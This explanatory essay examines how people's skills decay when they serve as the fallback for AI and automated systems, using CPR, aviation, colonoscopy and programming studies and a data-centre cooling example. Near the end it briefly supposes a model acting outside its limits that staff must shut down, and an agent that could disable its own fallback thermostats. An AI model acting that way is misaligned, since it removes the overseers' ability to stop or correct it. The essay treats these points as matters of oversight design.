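The Army's User's Decision Aid can roughly estimate the effect of such changes. The office worker's eight-step CPR test scored 116 points, which predicts that 36% of people would still do everything correctly after eight weeks. Removing the airway step, the breaths and the return to compressions leaves five steps, with three facts to remember. This raises the score to 123 and the prediction to 43%. If a screen also showed how deep and fast the compressions were, so that the rescuer could tell whether most steps were right, the score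 would be 131 and the prediction 51%. The feedback adds slightly more to the score than removing the three steps does.

After six months, however, the predictions are only 4% for the original procedure, 6% for the shorter one and 11% for the shorter one with a screen. These changes make refreshers more effective but do not replace them. Leaving out the breaths can also harm casualties who particularly need them, such as people who have nearly drowned.

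Unlike shorter procedures, clearer failure messages help people recognise what has gone wrong. On Air France 447, a single message naming the problem and the first action would have spared the crew much of the diagnosis. But such a message has to be right nearly every time, because people learn to ignore false alarms. Designers can test a new message on people who have not practised for a year, without telling them what will fail, and record what they do first.

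The most thorough change is to give the system a safe state, which it can enter and stay in without skilled action from anyone. For example, some machines stop when the operator lets go of a handle. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but after some failures they have something close to a safe state. On Air France 447, the altitude would at first have stayed nearly constant if the pilots had left the stick alone.

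Stopping costs money, so it is not always the best choice. Suppose that shutting down a plant costs $200,000 and a failed attempt to rescue it by hand costs $1 million, while a successful rescue costs nothing. Shutting down is cheaper on average whenever the attempt has more than a 20% chance of failing. If operators' skills decay like those of the class described earlier, 10% would fail just after training and 37% a year later. They should attempt the rescue only if they have practised within about the last five and a half months, and otherwise shut the plant down. The failure rate would probably be higher in a real emergency than in a test, which strengthens the case for shutting down.

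A shutdown to a safe state can also fail, so someone has to test it regularly. If it stops production too often, managers will be tempted to disable it. If it nearly always works, operators get even less practice for the times it fails, which is again the problem Bainbridge described.

### Choosing among the remedies

A short rule is to remove the need for skill where possible, and to train only for what remains:

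1. If the system can reach a safe state at an acceptable cost, make that the standard response and test it regularly.
2. If people often fail to recognise the emergency, improve the messages and use varied, unannounced drills before adding more practice of the steps.
3. If they recognise it and have time to read, give them a checklist and have them practise finding and using it.
4. If they have no time to read, cut the procedure to a few actions, train people well beyond the first correct attempt, and refresh those actions often enough to keep the worst-case loss within the chosen limit.

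People who fail their first attempt at a refresher should come back within days or weeks, and those who pass comfortably can wait longer.

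## People as the fallback when an AI system fails

Doctors use AI systems to find growths in the bowel, and programmers use them to write code. AI agents, which take actions by themselves to reach a goal, can also run machinery. If the system fails, a person often has to take over. A plan for this is a fallback branch, a course of action that an organisation approves in advance in case a system's normal operation fails. People get little practice at the work because the system normally does it, a problem Bainbridge described in older automation.

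### The person's part in a fallback branch

Someone has to approve the fallback, notice when it starts, carry it out and judge whether it is working. One person may do all of this, or several may share it.

Managers usually approve a fallback plan months before it is needed. A manager who signs a plan for the duty engineer to take over is predicting that engineer's future skill, and should ask when the engineers last did the task and how their first attempt went. Other plans require an engineer's approval during the emergency. If an AI agent asks permission to switch off half the servers and the engineer has one minute to answer, deciding requires nearly the same diagnosis as acting alone.

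People can easily notice a failure when the system sounds an alarm and hands over control, but it is much harder when the system doesn't detect the failure itself, for example because it relies on a broken sensor and keeps reporting normal temperatures.

It is hard to tell whether the fallback is working when the equipment responds slowly. Someone who expects an immediate effect may abandon a remedy that would have worked, or repeat it until it overshoots.

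### Fifteen minutes to restore the cooling

Suppose an AI agent controls the fans, pumps and water chillers that cool a data centre. One night the cooling stops. The agent cannot restart it, so it hands over to the duty engineer. The server hall is at 25°C and warms by 1°C a minute. The servers shut themselves down at 40°C, so the engineer has 15 minutes to restart the cooling.

| Part of the response | What it involves here | What is likely to fade |
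|---|---|---|
| Notice the handover | Hear the alarm and read the message | Little, if the alarm is distinctive |
| Recognise the fault | Tell a failed pump from a false reading or a wrong command by the agent | Probably a good deal, because the engineer seldom compares readings while the agent runs the plant |
| Remember the procedure | Recall where the manual controls are, which password opens them, and that the pumps must run before the chillers start | The password and the order of the steps, unless a card by the controls lists them |
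| Carry it out | Switch to manual control and start the equipment | Speed more than the movements themselves |
| Judge the result | Allow for the minutes before the hall begins to cool | The feel for how long the delay should be |

The last column is a forecast that applies the findings on soldiers and pilots to a new task. If it is right, a yearly drill in which an instructor announces a pump failure would refresh people's memory of the procedure but barely improve their ability to diagnose the failure.

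Speed matters because the engineers have a 15-minute deadline. Suppose freshly trained engineers take 12 minutes on average, with an SD of 3 minutes, and their times are normally distributed. About 84% would finish in time. Tatel's line for speed predicts an average loss of 0.52 SD after six months and 0.90 SD after a year. The average time would rise to about 13.6 and then 14.7 minutes, and the share who finish in time would fall to 68% and then 54%, even if they all did every step correctly.

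A silent failure is worse. If nobody notices it until an independent alarm sounds at 30°C, five minutes have already passed, and only about a quarter of the engineers would finish in the remaining ten, even among the freshly trained.

A simple first action could make up for much of this. If the engineer halves the servers' workload after three minutes, and their heat output also halves, the hall warms by only half a degree a minute. It then takes 24 minutes instead of 12 to warm by the remaining 12 degrees, which gives the engineer 27 minutes in all. Nearly everyone would finish in that time, even after a year without practice. But the engineer would need the authority to interrupt customers' work without phoning a manager first.

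Real handovers would be too rare to give engineers enough practice. If the agent hands over twice a year and ten engineers share the rota, each engineer takes over once every five years on average. Each has a 67% chance of going two years without a handover, by the formula for rare events used earlier. Adding engineers to the rota makes night shifts easier to fill but gives each person less experience.

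### Experts who work alongside AI

Skill decay that sets in while AI does the work is often called "deskilling", as in *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training. The best evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. As the doctor looks, AI software can mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the screen.

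Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more about as often in the second period without AI as in the first.

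An earlier Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), had found a clear drop. It covered 19 endoscopists who averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their four centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They counted adenomas of any size (polyps that can turn into cancer).

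| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained lower after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

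Skill decay is nevertheless an unlikely explanation. In the second period, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the examinations without AI, so they never stopped using the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, which more practice of the same kind might not reverse.

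The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the analysis rose by 74%. Tired or hurried doctors may find less, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without AI. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or something else had changed in the patients or the clinics.

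*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result "a contested first signal" and points out that two other measures did not fall significantly. One of these, the average number of adenomas per examination, is a weak objection because it still fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The other is more reassuring, because the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before.

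The Norwegian trial does not directly contradict the Polish one. It left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so doctors could have missed more small ones without affecting the result. It also measured performance over a series of examinations after the AI was removed, and these gave the doctors practice. A brief loss could have disappeared during data collection, much as people relearn a skill during a retest. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. With six experienced doctors, the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. Their confidence interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise.

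A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Experts who use AI may perform worse without it for a time, but nobody has shown that they forget how to do the work.

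### Beginners who learn with AI

People also fail as a fallback if they never learned the task. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, separate this problem from forgetting better than most studies do. They gave first-year computing students three programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 students. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%. On questions about the tasks, however, they scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, while the web search group scored 53% and 52%.

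Both groups forgot very little in two days, and the amounts did not differ significantly. The ChatGPT group did worse on the second test because they had learned less, not because they forgot faster. The experiment covered only two days, so it does not show what happens over months.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared 54 students who built a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built the game more accurately but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 SD. Everyone then extended the game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code.

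An engineer who takes over from an agent may be in a similar position. Someone with little understanding can manage for a while if the agent leaves the plant in good order, but that is unlikely after a failure.

Experienced workers can be beginners when the task is new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant, and both groups then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by those averages. The assisted group did not complete the programming task significantly faster.

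The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, so they had practised the skill needed when an AI system's code fails. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect the people rather than the approach.

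*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In a trial with about a thousand school students, access to a chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unassisted scores by 0.27 SD, and most of this gain remained a week later. After 45 days, the longest interval in the review, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied traditionally.

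Observational studies are mixed as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Practice patterns that suggest heavy AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later results from doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six endoscopists. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they had AI, and were neither clearly better nor clearly worse after it was removed.

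In the randomized experiments, people tend to learn less when the AI supplies the answer, and lose little or nothing when it explains or gives hints. When people are the fallback, this matters most for the next generation of staff. An engineer who ran the cooling by hand for ten years has skills to retain, but a successor who has only watched the agent may have none for a refresher course to restore.

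### The cost of suddenly losing help

People may also do worse just after an AI system stops helping them, even at something they have known for years. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment on reading code in which AI made no significant difference to accuracy, but those who had used it reacted more slowly in a later quiz without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people solved fraction problems after losing an AI assistant. In the first experiment, some participants had the assistant for 12 problems and then lost it without warning. They got 57% of the next three problems right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone from the start. However, the researchers had excluded weak participants based on their scores during the task, when the AI could hide weakness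 in the group that had it. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they screened participants with a test beforehand instead. The AI group then got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others, a smaller gap but still statistically significant.

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who worked alone had just solved a series of similar problems, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, so the AI group began the test with less recent practice. They may also have become less willing to struggle with a problem, as Liu and colleagues propose, but the evidence for this is weaker because the AI group skipped significantly more problems in the first experiment but not in the second.

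Other results differ. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants looked for the root cause of a problem, with or without AI, and then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier use of AI did no measurable harm and slightly helped participants with less education. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

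Experiments on drivers who take over from an automated car mostly concern this same short-term problem. Typically, a driver in a simulator is busy with another task when the car signals for a takeover, and the researchers time the response and record the steering and braking. Most participants drive by hand in everyday life, so these experiments chiefly measure how long people need to regain awareness of the traffic, and are poor evidence about a skill that someone has not used for a year.

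The duty engineer would take over without recent practice and without knowing the current situation. Unlike the manual operators Bainbridge described, the engineer cannot come in early to get a feel for the plant. A display that constantly shows what the agent is doing and why would help the engineer catch up faster, provided the engineer looks at it.

None of these studies measured how well people retain a rarely used procedure for taking over from an AI system. The closest ones tested skills that people still used, or things they had learned only days or weeks before. In a fairly small direct test, researchers could train engineers to take over the cooling in a simulator, let them work alongside the agent, and call half of them back without warning after a month and the rest after a year. If 84% of the first group and 54% of the second finished in time, as in the example, about 37 engineers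 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the makers and the users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or a similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

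Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it.

Neither article specifies how often overseers must practise, so an organisation could train an engineer once and argue that this meets the requirement. The requirement that overseers have authority is more concrete. In the cooling example, the engineer would have to be authorised to halve the servers' workload on the spot.

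An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. They might not apply to the cooling agent at all, because it is part of how the centre functions. The Act's list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its preamble describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre.

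### Practice, specialists or a fallback without skilled people

#### Keep the operators practised

People already on site know the plant, and the skill they need to take over from the agent can also help them notice its mistakes. *AI as Teammate* describes bringing back the displaced practice as the most straightforward remedy for deskilling, at least in principle. A data centre could have its engineers run the cooling by hand for one shift a month, with the agent watching and ready to step in. Experienced engineers would practise diagnosis on real equipment, and beginners would learn it. This would waste some electricity and carry a small risk of mistakes.

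Practice cannot help where the task exceeds human speed or ability. Suppose an AI agent adjusts 400 valves and fans every ten seconds. In 15 minutes it makes 36,000 adjustments, while an engineer who makes one every five seconds manages 180. Practice also cannot help if a failure does its damage within seconds, or if the person has to judge a plan too complex for anyone to follow.

This objection rules out taking over the agent's job, but emergencies seldom require that. If the designers have provided a single command for it, an engineer can set every fan to full speed and accept less efficient cooling until morning. Practice is worthwhile when the fallback is simpler than the AI system's task. An organisation that cannot name a simpler task should not rely on the operator, however well trained.

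#### Employ a team that drills full time

Engineers on a specialist team each get far more experience from the same number of failures. Suppose a company has ten data centres, each with two handovers a year and ten local engineers. Each local engineer takes over once in five years on average. If five specialists handled all 20 handovers instead, each would deal with four a year, 20 times as many, and they could spend the rest of their time on varied, unannounced drills. They would also see which failures recur and could improve the procedures.

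The main weakness of a shared specialist team is that the AI systems at several sites can fail at once. All ten sites may run the same software, so one bad update could stop the cooling everywhere on the same night. A specialist on duty who needs 12 minutes per site could save only one before the deadline. Specialists also depend on remote access, which the same fault may cut off, and they know each building less well than the people who work there. The team therefore suits failures that are slow or confined to one site. For faster or wider failures, it can help mainly by training others.

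AI developers need such a team if their plans rely on staff to shut down or contain a model that acts outside its limits. A written shutdown plan, like a valid CPR card, shows that someone prepared, perhaps long ago. A record of unannounced drills would be better evidence. It should include how long staff took to notice the problem, whether their first attempt stopped every running copy of the model, and whether anyone hesitated over who had the authority to stop it. Publishing these results, including the failed attempts, would give outsiders a reason to trust the plan.

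#### Design a fallback that needs no skilled person

The third approach removes the retention problem because it doesn't rely on people remembering a procedure. In the data centre, simple thermostats could take over whenever the agent stops responding or the hall gets too warm, and run all the working cooling equipment at full power. They react within seconds, at every site at once. If this used an extra 500 kilowatts for a day, it would cost $1,200 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

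Designers can provide only for failures they have thought of. Thermostats cannot help if the pump has broken or their own sensors are wrong. They also have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can change their settings can disable the fallback by mistake. Some tasks have no safe state. A doctor whose polyp-detection software fails during an examination can stop and book another appointment, but a surgeon halfway through an operation cannot just stop.

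For the data centre, the automatic fallback is the best choice for the first 15 minutes, because it costs little and many engineers would be too late. If the agent is at fault and the equipment still works, the engineer would also have hours instead of minutes to find the cause, enough to read a checklist and phone a specialist. The engineers would still need practice at diagnosis, because a broken pump would leave them only the original 15 minutes. The thermostats also need regular tests, and the most realistic test is to switch the agent off on an ordinary working day while the engineers watch.
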